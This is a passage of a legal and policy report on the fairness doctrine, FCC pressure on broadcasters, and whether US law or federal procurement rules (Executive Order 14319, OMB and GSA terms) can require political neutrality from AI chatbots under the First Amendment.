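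The FCC ended the doctrine on August 4, 1987, when it voted 4–0 not to penalise WTVH, a station in Syracuse, New York. The Syracuse Peace Council, an activist group, had complained that the station ran advertisements promoting a nuclear plant without airing the other side. The FCC held that the doctrine violated the First Amendment. It argued that new stations and cable channels had made the scarcity argument obsolete, and that the doctrine failed even *Red Lion*'s lenient test because it reduced the debate it was meant to promote.

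In *Syracuse Peace Council v. FCC* (1989), an appeals court upheld the decision without ruling on the constitutional question. *Red Lion* is therefore still binding precedent, and the Congressional Research Service concluded that it was uncertain whether a revived doctrine would survive. The personal attack and political editorial rules lasted until 2000, when an appeals court ordered the FCC to repeal them. The doctrine's text stayed in the federal rulebook until August 2011, when the FCC deleted it after House Republicans asked it to.

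### Pressure on broadcasters since 2025

The FCC kept other powers over political content, and Brendan Carr, its chairman since January 2025, has used them more aggressively than his recent predecessors. One of these, the news distortion policy, forbids stations from deliberately falsifying the news. Within days of becoming chairman, Carr revived a complaint his predecessor had dismissed about how CBS edited an interview with Kamala Harris, the 2024 Democratic presidential candidate. At the time, CBS's parent company, Paramount, needed FCC approval for its sale to Skydance. The FCC approved the sale in July 2025, after Skydance promised a range of viewpoints and an ombudsman to hear complaints of bias.

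Another power is the equal-time rule, which is older than the fairness doctrine and covers only candidates. A station that puts one candidate on the air must offer the same time to the candidate's opponents, except in newscasts, news interviews and other genuine news programmes. According to *Unequal Enforcement of the Equal Time Rule* (Terry and Ugland, 2026), the FCC long treated talk shows, even *The Tonight Show*, as news interviews. On January 21, 2026, the FCC told television stations that it would no longer presume that daytime and late-night talk shows qualify. Soon afterwards, Carr confirmed an investigation of *The View*, an ABC talk show whose hosts often criticise Trump. ABC replied that the FCC had already ruled the show exempt (Fortune, 2026).

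*The View* has since cut its bookings of political candidates, Tani (2026) reported in July in *‘The View’ throttles back political candidate bookings following FCC inquiry*. The show had interviewed no Democrats in competitive races since February, according to Cortright (2026) in *‘The View’ Holds Off Interviewing Democrats in Competitive Races*. A show can avoid owing candidates equal time by not interviewing any. One programme's bookings are limited evidence, but they fit the pattern that the FCC described in 1985.

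The strongest pressure has been on ABC's licences. In September 2025, after the ABC comedian Jimmy Kimmel joked about the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, Carr said, "we can do this the easy way or the hard way". ABC briefly suspended Kimmel. On April 27, 2026, Trump told ABC to fire Kimmel over another joke. The next day, the FCC ordered all eight ABC-owned stations to apply for renewal by May 28, according to Bloomberg Law's *FCC Plans Early Review of ABC Licenses After Kimmel Flap* (2026).

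Licences now normally last eight years. According to an FCC document from April, denying a renewal requires public comment and then a full hearing before an administrative law judge, which can take months or years. In its lawsuit against the FCC, ABC (2026) said the orders to renew came between 2.5 years early, for its station in Durham, North Carolina, and 5.2 years early, for its station in Philadelphia. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which supports journalists in legal disputes, noted that the FCC had not demanded an early renewal in more than five decades.

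The FCC's stated reason for the review was possible employment discrimination in diversity programmes at Disney, ABC's parent company. But Carr had made clear that the review would also consider whether the stations served the public interest, according to Reason's *A Federal Judge Blocks the FCC's Review of ABC's Licenses* (2026). Conservative groups petitioned the FCC to deny the renewals because of ABC's alleged bias.

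On November 25, 2026, Judge Loren AliKhan temporarily blocked the FCC's review of ABC's licenses. *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC licenses as commissioner praises ruling* (Commander, 2026) quotes her finding that this was "not a close case" and that ABC would probably succeed on its claim of retaliation for protected speech. *Judge blocks FCC push for early license review for ABC* (Kunzelman and Bedayn, 2026) reports that she refused to issue a broader order against any formal or informal threat to ABC's editorial choices, because ABC had not specified what future threats it feared. The FCC called the ruling wrong and said it expected to win eventually.

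Fowler, the Republican chairman who began the fairness doctrine's repeal, supports ABC. TechFreedom, a think tank that opposes the review, calls the FCC's threats a new fairness doctrine, far more dangerous than the old one. Both depend on the fear of losing a licence. But the old doctrine was a published rule for every station, with a procedure and decades of rulings to consult, while ABC has to guess which joke or interview might bring the next order.

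### What carries over to chatbots

The legal basis for requiring balance from broadcasters applies poorly to chatbots. A company needs no federal licence to offer a chatbot, and one chatbot doesn't stop another from working. The nearest equivalent to scarce frequencies is that only a few companies can afford to train a leading model. But in *Red Lion* the government itself had kept the other applicants off the air. High costs also keep people from starting newspapers, and those costs have never justified a balance rule for the press.

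AI companies have a similar incentive to stay silent if an agency punishes slanted answers but not refusals. A company can reduce its risk by filtering out political questions, much as a station could drop a series on cults. An agency could guard against this more easily than the FCC could. To enforce the duty to cover public issues, the FCC would have had to monitor every station and know which issues mattered in each community. A tester can send every chatbot the same thousand political questions and count the refusals, as Anthropic already does for a handful of models.

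Balance is also cheaper for a chatbot, which can add a paragraph on the other side at almost no cost, whereas a station had to give up airtime it could have sold. The user sees both views together, while many of Hargis's listeners would have missed Cook's reply. But violations are harder to prove, because a chatbot can answer two users differently, while a broadcast was the same for everyone. A screenshot of one bad answer is therefore weaker evidence than a tape of one bad programme. The FCC judged a station's programming as a whole, and the equivalent for a chatbot would be to test a large sample of its answers.

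Officials would still have to decide which views are responsible enough to include, and the doctrine never produced a formula for that. Complaints could also still be used politically. Party activists could file them about chatbots as cheaply as they did about radio programmes, and the company could spend far more answering each one. AI companies have no broadcast licence to lose, but many want government contracts or need approval for a merger. Paramount's sale shows that an official can get promises about viewpoints without revoking a licence.

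## Could a US law make private chatbots politically neutral?

In *Red Lion*, the Supreme Court let the government require balance from broadcasters because the government had given them scarce frequencies. A law requiring private chatbots to be neutral would have no such basis. Judges would apply the ordinary First Amendment rules, which rarely let the government make private speakers present views they want to leave out. The government's best defense would be that a chatbot's answers are nobody's speech.

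### Whose speech is a chatbot's answer?

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether the United States should have a carbon tax, and it argues in favour. Nobody at the company saw the question or chose the words of the answer, the user didn't write them, and a computer program has no constitutional rights. Anyone who thinks the First Amendment protects the answer has to connect it to a person who has rights.

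A chatbot's answers could count as its developer's speech. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment fully protects video games, even though what appears on the screen depends on the player. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) argues that the design choices behind a language model deserve the same protection. *In the Matter of the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026), by the digital-rights groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, adds that nobody can complete post-training without choosing which answers to reward. In their view, every chatbot reflects its developer's judgements, and the First Amendment protects those judgements as it protects an editor's.

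The speaker could also be the user. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein treats the chatbot as the user's instrument, so a ban on generating some text restricts the person who asked for it. This view fits a candidate who wants a speech to deliver, but it fits poorly when someone asks about a carbon tax to learn about it, because that person isn't trying to say anything.

The First Amendment might instead protect the user as a listener, in which case no one would have to decide who is speaking. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans request delivery of communist propaganda mailed from abroad. The law violated the First Amendment rights of Americans who wanted to read the material, even though the foreign senders had no such rights.

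In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, Salib (2024) rejects the developer and user theories and thinks the listener theory offers only weak protection. Salib argues that a game designer with a message makes the whole game fit it, whereas the makers of a language model want a program that can write about anything, including subjects they know nothing about. Post-training can give a model values or a style, but Salib compares this to a mother teaching her child to be kind, which doesn't make her the author of every kind thing the child later says. The user isn't the author either, just as someone who asks a friend for a haiku hasn't written it.

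Salib's argument about listeners' rights relies on *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972). American professors wanted to hear a Belgian Marxist whom the government had barred from the country, and the Supreme Court ruled against them because the government had a legitimate and genuine reason for refusing him entry. If chatbot users have only this kind of right, the government would need little more than a good reason to regulate what they read. Sunstein had earlier argued that *Kleindienst* depended on the government's special power over immigration, but Salib rejects that reading. *Lamont* also counts against Salib's view, though he reads it as a case about forcing dissidents to identify themselves.

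Salib's argument is more convincing for topics like rootworms than for politics, because companies do decide how their chatbots should discuss abortion or immigration, and they write those decisions into rating guidelines and system prompts. Salib accepts that training a model may be expressive even if its answers are not, and a neutrality law would regulate that training. He was also defending safety rules, such as limits on instructions for chemical weapons. He doubts that listeners' rights, even if weak, would allow the government to warp what people can hear "in service of political orthodoxy".

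Other sceptics reach Salib's conclusion with different arguments, which the legal publication Lawfare has surveyed. Mackenzie Austin and Max Levy argue that speech requires "speech certainty", which the Columbia Journalism Review explains as speakers knowing what they said when they said it. David Atkinson, Jena Hwang and Jacob Morrison argue that models do not intend to communicate. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Of Slop and Swarms* proposes a compromise borrowed from copyright law, in which judges would first check whether a human contributed any expression. A company could argue that its written policy on political answers is such a contribution.

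Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a similar issue in her concurrence in *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), a Supreme Court case about social media. She reasoned that if people decide to remove posts that support a certain candidate and write an algorithm to find them, the algorithm carries out their choice, which the First Amendment protects. She asked whether a human being has still made an expressive choice if the owners just tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and the tool works out what is hateful, but she left the question open.

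Under her distinction, a chatbot company could point to a human decision if it had written down how its model should treat both sides of the abortion debate. Its claim would be weaker if it trained the model only to write whatever users rate highly, even if the resulting chatbot had a stronger political lean.

Barrett also noted that foreign companies located abroad have no First Amendment rights. A Chinese developer such as DeepSeek might therefore be unable to challenge a neutrality law in its own name, though its American users could still sue as listeners.

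### The ruling in *Garcia*

A federal judge in Florida faced some of these theories in 2025, in a lawsuit against the chatbot developer Character Technologies. Megan Garcia had sued the company after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, which she blamed on his conversations with a chatbot modelled on *Game of Thrones*. The case raised a new legal question, according to *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* by FIRE, a free-speech group that sided with the company. Character Technologies asked the judge to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. It compared its chatbots to the characters that players meet in video games, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025).

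On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She wrote that the company had failed to explain why words strung together by a language model are speech, as Legal Newsline reported, and that at this stage of the case she was "not prepared to hold" that they are. She did not accept the developer theory, but according to the Free Speech Center, she allowed the company to use the listener theory and assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's words.

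AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) criticised Conway's reasoning, and FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) urged an early appeal. The parties settled in January 2026, before an appeals court had ruled. The decision therefore carries little weight as precedent. A trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other judges, and Conway left the issue undecided rather than ruling against the company. The case also concerned a company's responsibility for a child's death. A judge who lets such a claim proceed might still object to a law dictating how chatbots discuss taxes.

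FIRE warns in *Why we shouldn’t let the government hit mute on AI speech* that if courts deny First Amendment protection to AI output, nothing would stop officials from dictating what chatbots say. This overstates the risk, because users would probably keep some right to receive information. But if a court denied protection to both companies and users, officials would have nearly the power FIRE fears.

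### Why the government usually may not compel speech

If the First Amendment protects a chatbot's answers, a neutrality law conflicts with a line of Supreme Court cases that began with *West Virginia v. Barnette* (1943). That case, about saluting the flag, established that the government may not make people profess a belief, and the Court has since extended the rule to situations closer to that of a chatbot company.

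*Wooley v. Maynard* (1977) concerned carrying a message rather than professing it. New Hampshire had fined and jailed George Maynard, a Jehovah's Witness, for covering the motto "Live Free or Die" on his car's licence plate. The Court held that the state could not use his car to display the motto, even though few people would take a state motto for the driver's own opinion.

In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court had already protected editors against Florida's right-of-reply law for newspapers. The justices spent six pages on the complaint that a few media companies had gained too much power over public opinion and expressed some sympathy, but struck down the law anyway. They added that the law would fail even if printing the reply cost the newspaper nothing. This weakens the argument that a chatbot rule is acceptable because an extra paragraph is nearly free.

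*Pacific Gas & Electric v. Public Utilities Commission* (1986) applied *Tornillo* to a company outside the media. The utility sent customers a newsletter with their bills, and California ordered the utility to include material from a consumer group with different views on energy. The Court rejected the order, although no single opinion had a majority. The state's wish to offer customers more varied views did not justify making the company carry arguments it disagreed with.

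In *Hurley v. Irish-American Gay, Lesbian and Bisexual Group of Boston* (1995), the organisers of a St. Patrick's Day parade had admitted almost every group that applied, and the parade had no clear common message. The Court held unanimously that they could still exclude a group that wanted to express gay pride. A speaker therefore doesn't lose protection by accepting nearly every message. This only partly answers Salib's point that a language model can write about anything, because people had chosen the groups in the parade.

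*303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023) is the case closest to a chatbot's work, because it concerned text and graphics made to order. Lorie Smith, a web designer in Colorado, did not want to create wedding websites for same-sex couples, and the Court held 6–3 that the state could not make her. A website can be the designer's speech even if a customer commissions it. But Smith would have designed the sites herself, and both sides agreed that they would be expressive. A court could therefore accept the ruling and still doubt that a company speaks through text that no employee has read.

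### When the Supreme Court has allowed it

The government has won when a regulated company or school was not expressing anything by hosting other people. In *PruneYard v. Robins* (1980), the Supreme Court let California require a shopping mall owner to let visitors hand out leaflets, because he did not claim that the mall had a message. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Court let Congress require law schools to allow military recruiters to interview students on campus. The schools objected to the military's policy on gay service members, but the Court held that hosting interviews was not speech by the schools.

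These cases would help a government only if running a chatbot were like owning a mall. The comparison is poor because the mall's visitors brought their own leaflets, whereas a neutrality law would require the company's own product to generate the opposing argument.

*Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* is more useful to a government. Congress had required cable companies to carry local television stations. In 1994 the Court agreed that choosing channels is a form of speech, but it applied intermediate scrutiny, and in 1997 it upheld the rule. Congress wanted to keep local stations in business for households without cable, whatever opinions those stations aired. A government could cite *Turner* to defend a rule requiring phone makers to let people choose among rival chatbots, because the rule would increase variety without any official judging an answer.

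In *Moody*, Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito also said courts should consider whether large platforms are common carriers, which must serve all comers, as railways and telephone companies do. The doctrine might justify requiring a chatbot company to sell subscriptions to Republicans and Democrats alike. Using it to require politically balanced answers would be much harder, because a chatbot composes its replies rather than passing on what customers say, as a telephone company does.

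### *Moody v. NetChoice*

*Moody* is the most important precedent because it concerned an attempt to correct political bias in a digital product. In 2021, Florida and Texas passed laws against what their politicians saw as censorship of conservatives on social media:

- Florida's law covered platforms with more than $100 million in annual revenue or more than 100 million monthly users. They could not demote posts by or about political candidates, and they had to apply their rules consistently.
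- Texas's law covered platforms with more than 50 million monthly users. They could not remove, demote or otherwise disfavour a post because of its viewpoint.

Both laws also required platforms that removed a post to tell the user why. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Facebook and YouTube, challenged both. The appeals court for Florida blocked most of that state's law. The appeals court for Texas upheld the Texas law, reasoning that moderating posts is not speech and that, even if it were, the state could regulate it to protect a diversity of ideas.

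On July 1, 2024, all nine justices agreed to set aside both decisions and send the cases back on procedural grounds. Because NetChoice had attacked the laws as a whole instead of particular uses of them, it had to show that the unconstitutional uses substantially outweighed the constitutional ones. The lower courts had considered little besides Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage. They had not asked whether the laws also covered direct messages, Gmail or Uber and, if so, whether that was constitutional.

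Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion then explained where the Texas appeals court had gone wrong, so that it would not repeat the mistake. Facebook and YouTube use algorithms to apply their written standards for what to remove, demote or label. The resulting feed is the company's own expressive product, like an opinion page, even though other people write the posts, the platforms accept most of them, and nobody would mistake a single post for Facebook's opinion. Under Texas's law, the platforms could no longer disfavour posts for supporting Nazi ideology or discouraging vaccination.

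A neutrality rule can encourage silence. At oral argument, Texas's lawyer explained that a platform could remove every post about Al-Qaeda but could not remove only the posts in favour of it. A chatbot company under a similar rule would likewise have to choose between answering on terms it dislikes and avoiding the subject.

Kagan then rejected Texas's reason for the law, which was to correct the mix of opinions on the platforms. She wrote that it is "no job for government" to "un-bias" private expression it thinks biased. Governments can promote variety by other means, such as competition law, but may not change what private speakers say to achieve a better balance. Because Texas's aim is invalid even under intermediate scrutiny, the majority did not need to decide whether strict scrutiny applied.

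Six justices joined the part of the opinion that sets out this principle, and five joined the part that applies it to Texas. Alito, joined by Thomas and Gorsuch, called the discussion unnecessary and wrote that the only binding holding was that NetChoice had not yet proved its case. He has a point, since the cases would have gone back to the lower courts without the discussion. But the majority wrote it specifically to guide those courts, and it follows from *Tornillo*, *Pacific Gas* and *Hurley*, so a judge would need a good reason to ignore it.

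The majority left open several questions that bear on chatbots. It did not consider feeds that respond only to a user's behaviour, without any standards set by the company, or decide how the laws apply to services other than the main feeds. It also did not answer Barrett's questions about AI. Alito asked whether an AI model's decisions are as expressive as a human editor's, since programmers often don't understand why their models make them.

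No outside user wrote a chatbot's answer, so the company can say more plausibly than Facebook that the content is its own. But its claim is weaker in another way, because Facebook applies its standards to posts that already exist, whereas the company can only influence answers that its model has yet to write.

### Testing a one-sentence law

Suppose Congress passed this law and a chatbot company sued over it: "A company that offers a chatbot to the public shall ensure that its answers to political questions fairly present the main opposing views."

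The government and the company would immediately disagree about which chatbots the law covers. Techdirt describes Truthly, a chatbot marketed as having a Catholic outlook. Read literally, the law would require Truthly to present the case against the Church's teaching on abortion. The government could ask the judge to read the law as limited to general-purpose chatbots, or Congress could exempt products with a declared outlook. Neither step would settle what counts as a "political question". The company would ask whether the cause of global warming counts, and whether its chatbot may still write a one-sided speech for a candidate who requests it.

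The procedural problem that stopped NetChoice would probably matter less here, because every application of a chatbot neutrality law would change what a chatbot writes about politics. The Florida and Texas laws may have had many harmless applications, such as those affecting private messages.

Such a law would almost certainly be content-based, since it would single out answers about politics. The government's best precedent for arguing otherwise is *City of Renton v. Playtime Theatres* (1986), in which the Supreme Court treated a zoning rule for adult cinemas as content-neutral because its purpose was to prevent crime nearby. Salib uses the same case to defend limits on AI output that could help someone make a weapon. But Congress would fear that a slanted chatbot would persuade its users, and a law meant to prevent that is about the content of speech.

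It is less clear that the law discriminates by viewpoint. Public Knowledge and its co-authors argue that even a blanket neutrality standard does, because it bars a company from building a chatbot with its own outlook. The government would reply that left-wing and right-wing companies have the same duty. A judge could leave this question open, because a content-based rule for protected speech normally faces strict scrutiny anyway. AEI's *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability* notes that laws rarely survive that test.

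The government would therefore try to avoid strict scrutiny by disputing whether the answers are protected speech:

| How a judge might classify the answers | Likely test | Prospects for the law |
|---|---|---|
| Speech of the company or the user | Strict scrutiny | Very poor |
| A tool that people use to produce speech | Intermediate scrutiny | Poor, because *Moody* rejected rebalancing as an aim even under this test |
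| Output with no protected speaker, which users have some right to receive | Unsettled; in Salib's view, a legitimate and genuine reason may be enough | Uncertain, especially if the rule favours some viewpoints |
| Not speech, with no right to receive it | A reasonable link to a legitimate purpose | Good |

Whichever test a court applied, the government would need a stronger justification than balance. Its best argument would be that chatbots can manipulate people, since chatbots instructed to argue for a policy have shifted opinion more than a human advocate did, and a few companies supply most of the answers people get. The company would reply that *Tornillo* rejected a similar argument about powerful newspapers, and that political speech is meant to persuade. It would add that most of the evidence comes from chatbots instructed to persuade, whereas the law would cover every ordinary answer.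 Texas also described its aim as preventing "viewpoint discrimination" by the platforms. Kagan replied that the First Amendment forbids viewpoint discrimination by governments, not by private companies.

On the law's fit with its goal, the government would stress that the law restricts little, since a company's chatbot could still express any opinion as long as it presented the other side alongside it. The company would point to less restrictive measures. For example, Congress could promote competition or publish its own information, and companies could tell users about a slant, which made a chatbot less persuasive in one experiment. The company would add that the law does not cover newspapers, talk radio and campaign advertisements, which also try to change votes. Companies could also comply by having their chatbots refuse political questions, which would leave users with less information.

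If the court accepts that somebody's speech is at stake, the company has the better argument at nearly every step. In *Why the First Amendment Protects AI*, Barthold (2026) argues that most current proposals to regulate AI, such as banning AI companions for minors, are content-based and would fail strict scrutiny. Barthold is a lawyer at TechFreedom and filed a brief supporting NetChoice in *Moody*. Courts may be more lenient towards laws that protect children than Barthold's argument suggests. A neutrality law would be harder to defend than those laws because the Court in *Moody* rejected its central purpose.

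### Bills on political bias

Legislators have mostly proposed narrower measures than the one-sentence law. In 2025, Texas considered an early version of its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act that would have barred online services from using AI to remove or demote users because of their political speech. The legislature dropped that provision, which would have had the same defect as the Texas law in *Moody* when applied to curated feeds.

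The act that took effect on January 1, 2026, instead forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system with the sole intent of infringing constitutional rights. This ban does little to limit political slant, because a private chatbot that argues for one party doesn't infringe a user's First Amendment rights. A prosecutor would also have to prove that infringing rights was the system's only purpose.

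Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a draft national AI law in March 2026 that would require audits of high-risk AI systems for bias based on political affiliation. The constitutional problem depends on what the auditor examines. If a bank's AI system rejects loan applications from registered Republicans, the audit covers decisions about customers, and banning such decisions regulates conduct. But the law concerns speech if the auditor scores a chatbot's answers about immigration.

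A law requiring companies to audit their chatbots for political bias would be easier to defend than one requiring balance, as long as a bad score had no consequences. Penalizing companies for failing the audit would turn it into a neutrality mandate, with neutrality defined by the auditor's test. Requiring companies to publish their scores would raise the separate question of compelled disclosure. Courts are more lenient towards required disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial, but a political bias score would have trouble qualifying because it depends so heavily on the choice of test.

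A bill could also forbid "viewpoint discrimination" by AI. Such a bill might require companies to serve customers of every party on equal terms. That would resemble existing laws against discrimination by businesses, some of which cover political affiliation, and it would have a fair chance in court. Or the bill might require a chatbot to help equally with opposing requests, which is what a paired-prompt test measures. A company whose chatbot would write a speech for gun control would then have to let it write one against gun control. *303 Creative* suggests that the government can't require this of a human writer, so this version's survival in court would again depend on whether the company is speaking through its chatbot.

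According to Public Knowledge and its co-authors, the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, published on March 20, 2026, proposes letting Americans seek redress when a federal agency tries to censor expression on AI platforms or dictate the information they provide. Congress could pass such a law without restricting any company's speech, because the law would restrain officials.

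## May the US government buy only models it considers neutral?

Congress would probably lose in court if it required every private chatbot to be politically balanced. An agency buying a chatbot for its own staff has much more freedom, because it can specify the product it wants and a company that dislikes the terms can decline to sell. Those terms become constitutionally risky when they also control what the company tells everyone else. This can easily happen with language models, since companies often sell nearly the same model to agencies and the public.

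### What the executive order requires

Executive Order 14319 directs agency heads to buy only language models "developed in accordance with" the Unbiased AI Principles. The order's neutrality principle requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). It also bars developers from intentionally encoding partisan judgments, unless users prompt those judgments or can readily see them.

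In the order's opening section, Trump says DEI in an AI model includes distorting facts about race or sex, manipulating how often each race or sex appears in the model's outputs, discriminating by race or sex, and incorporating concepts such as "critical race theory, transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism". Distorting facts would be a fault in a model of any political lean. But the order doesn't specify whether a model that explains critical race theory accurately, without endorsing it, counts as incorporating it.

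All the ideas and examples in the order come from one side of politics. Besides the altered Popes and Vikings, Trump mentions a model that refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for other races. In a Washington Post article reprinted by Jewish World Review, Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, said the order itself is not neutral because it rules out certain left-leaning viewpoints but no right-leaning ones.

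The exception for prompted judgments covers ordinary office work, such as writing a one-sided memo when an Education Department employee asks for the best case for ending a loan programme. Another exception covers judgments that users can readily see. Trump told the White House budget office to let vendors satisfy this exception by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications or test results. A company could therefore argue that its model complies because it has published the instruction that tilts the answers. On that reading, the order mainly bans hidden slants. But the sentence requiring "neutral, nonpartisan tools" has no such exception, so an official could still reject a model with a disclosed slant.

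Agencies enforce the order through their contracts. If a vendor breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable period, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for decommissioning the model. Outsiders cannot sue under the order, so a rival company or a member of the public who thinks an agency has bought a slanted model needs another legal ground.

### The budget office's memo

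On December 11, 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, told agencies how to carry out the order. Its Memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), makes following the principles largely a matter of paperwork. The memo restates the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". Axios observed that it reads more like the government's usual treatment of high-risk contracts, and that it uses "woke" only when citing the order's title.

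Whenever an agency seeks offers for a language model, it must request:

- an acceptable use policy, which sets out what customers may do with the model
- a model, system or data card, which typically summarises the training, known risks and test scores
- guides or tutorials for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.

A vendor can supply all of this without showing that its model is neutral. An agency that wants more assurance, perhaps because its chatbot will answer the public, can ask for the system prompt, the kinds of output that filters block, and the training steps that affect accuracy. It can also ask about training done abroad and changes made to comply with any other government's rules. Kraus (2025) notes in *OMB Releases Guidance on Trump's 'Woke AI' Executive Order* that this includes the rules of US states. The vendor may have to hand over the results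 of its own bias tests, such as OMB's example of testing with pairs of prompts on political topics. OMB doesn't set a score that a model must reach, and it advises agencies not to demand sensitive technical data such as a model's weights.

Agencies should designate the neutrality requirements as material to eligibility and payment, so that they can terminate the contract for default if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. A contractor that defaults may have to pay the extra cost of a replacement, and the default can count against it in later bids. Under the False Claims Act, the government can also recover three times its losses from a contractor that knowingly lies about something material to get paid. A company would therefore be safer handing over its test results than certifying that its model is neutral.

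The requirements applied immediately to new purchases, and agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their procedures. Agencies must change existing contracts only where practicable, and at the latest before using an option to extend them. OMB exempted national security systems but encouraged agencies to apply the memo to them too. These include intelligence and weapons systems, but not routine ones such as payroll. The memo expires after two years unless OMB's director decides otherwise, while Trump's order has no expiry date.

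### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other agencies use to order goods and services, so its standard terms affect much of the federal market. The GSA spent most of 2026 trying to write the principles into a contract clause.

GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft published in March, required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to follow the principles. It named DEI as a forbidden dogma and omitted the order's exception for judgments that users prompt or can readily see. It also allowed GSA to test a model at any time with its own benchmarks, which GSA had no duty to disclose.

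The June draft was milder on many points but stricter on neutrality. According to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, contractors now had to "ensure" compliance, not just make efforts towards it. The draft no longer named DEI, but it listed ways a developer might introduce ideological content, such as by choosing training data. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the draft also required GSA to give contractors written notice and a chance to fix the problem before ending a contract for cause.

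Contractors objected that they couldn't ensure this, because many of them build services for agencies on a model that another company trained. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, quotes a coalition of contractors as saying that companies in this position "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality". The data-analysis company Palantir called it irrational to hold a platform responsible for everything a third party's model does, and urged GSA to withdraw the rule. The software trade group BSA asked for a "commercially reasonable efforts" standard and for widely available tests instead of undisclosed government ones.

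GSA conceded much of this. It released the final clause at the end of September, and the clause became mandatory on October 19, 2026.

| Term | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's duty | "Commercial efforts" to follow both principles | Ensure that the model follows both principles | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity |
| Ban on encoding partisan or ideological judgments | Yes | Yes | Removed |
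| Government's own tests | Yes, including for "unsolicited ideological content" | Yes | Yes, including for "unsolicited ideological content" |
| Suspension of the model | Until the contractor fixes the problem | Until the contractor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Contractor's liability for decommissioning | Reasonable costs | Capped | At most 25% of the affected order |

Contractors must still supply documents about the Unbiased AI Principles on request, and they have seven days to report a change that materially increases bias in a model's outputs. The clause applies only to AI that the government buys, not to tools a contractor uses internally, according to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. It is a "class deviation", a policy that stays in effect until GSA withdraws it or replaces it with a formal rule after public comment. The law firm Wiley's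 alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* reports that GSA planned to put the clause into its main catalogue of standing contracts on November 6.

Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, said "Hallelujah" about the removal of the principles and described the requirement as technically and contractually unworkable (Will 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). But the final clause is somewhat lopsided, because the contractor's written duty is now mostly about factual accuracy, while the government can still test for ideological content, which it has not defined. It can also suspend a model that fails, even if the contractor made every reasonable effort.

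GSA couldn't repeal Trump's order either, and the order still requires agencies to put the principles in their contracts. The Pentagon has prepared three templates for this purpose. Its contracting policy chief, John Tenaglia, attached them to a memo of October 20, 2026, that called compliance mandatory, Harper reported. Staff use one to choose which documents a purchase requires, another to tell bidders what to submit, and the third to write the contract terms. Each part of the military can adapt the templates to the risk of the purchase. A company may therefore face stricter neutrality terms when it sells to the army than when it sells through GSA.

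### The government as a customer

*Rust v. Sullivan* (1991) is the most helpful precedent for the government. The health department had barred clinics from using federal family-planning grants to counsel patients about abortion or refer them for one. The Supreme Court upheld the rule by 5 votes to 4, reasoning that the government can pay for one activity without paying for the alternative. It stressed that the rule restricted only the funded project, so the clinics could still provide and defend abortion through separate programmes.

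The Supreme Court later explained *Rust* as a case about government speech, which is speech that the government makes itself or buys to convey its own message. The government can choose the viewpoint of that speech. For example, a health department that pays for anti-smoking posters doesn't have to pay for posters in favour of smoking. A chatbot on an agency's website fits this category well, because the public will take its answers as the agency's. A chatbot that drafts internal memos fits less well, since it conveys no message until an employee adopts the draft. But the agency is then choosing a tool for its own work, and nobody outside the agency loses the chance to speak.

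Jain's complaint about one-sidedness may therefore carry little weight in court. A regulation that banned only left-wing ideas would almost certainly be unconstitutional, but a government can favour either side when it chooses its own words, and its successor can reverse that choice. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Evaluating the 'Woke AI' Executive Order* (2025) quotes law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who concludes that the order is probably constitutional and that its principles are reasonable, though imperfectly expressed.

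A ruling on related orders supports the same conclusion. In May 2025, Judge Timothy Kelly refused to block several of Trump's directives against DEI in federal grants and contracts. Kelly wrote in his opinion, attached to *Defendants Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2025), that the government "need not subsidize the exercise of constitutional rights" in order to respect them. The decision was only preliminary, and Kelly rejected half of the challenges because the plaintiffs had not shown that the directives harmed them.

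### Conditions that go too far

The Constitution limits the terms the government can set for a contract, even though nobody has a right to one. An unconstitutional condition is a requirement that someone give up a constitutional right in order to receive a government benefit or contract. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013) explains that the rule against such conditions applies even if the government had no obligation to offer the benefit.

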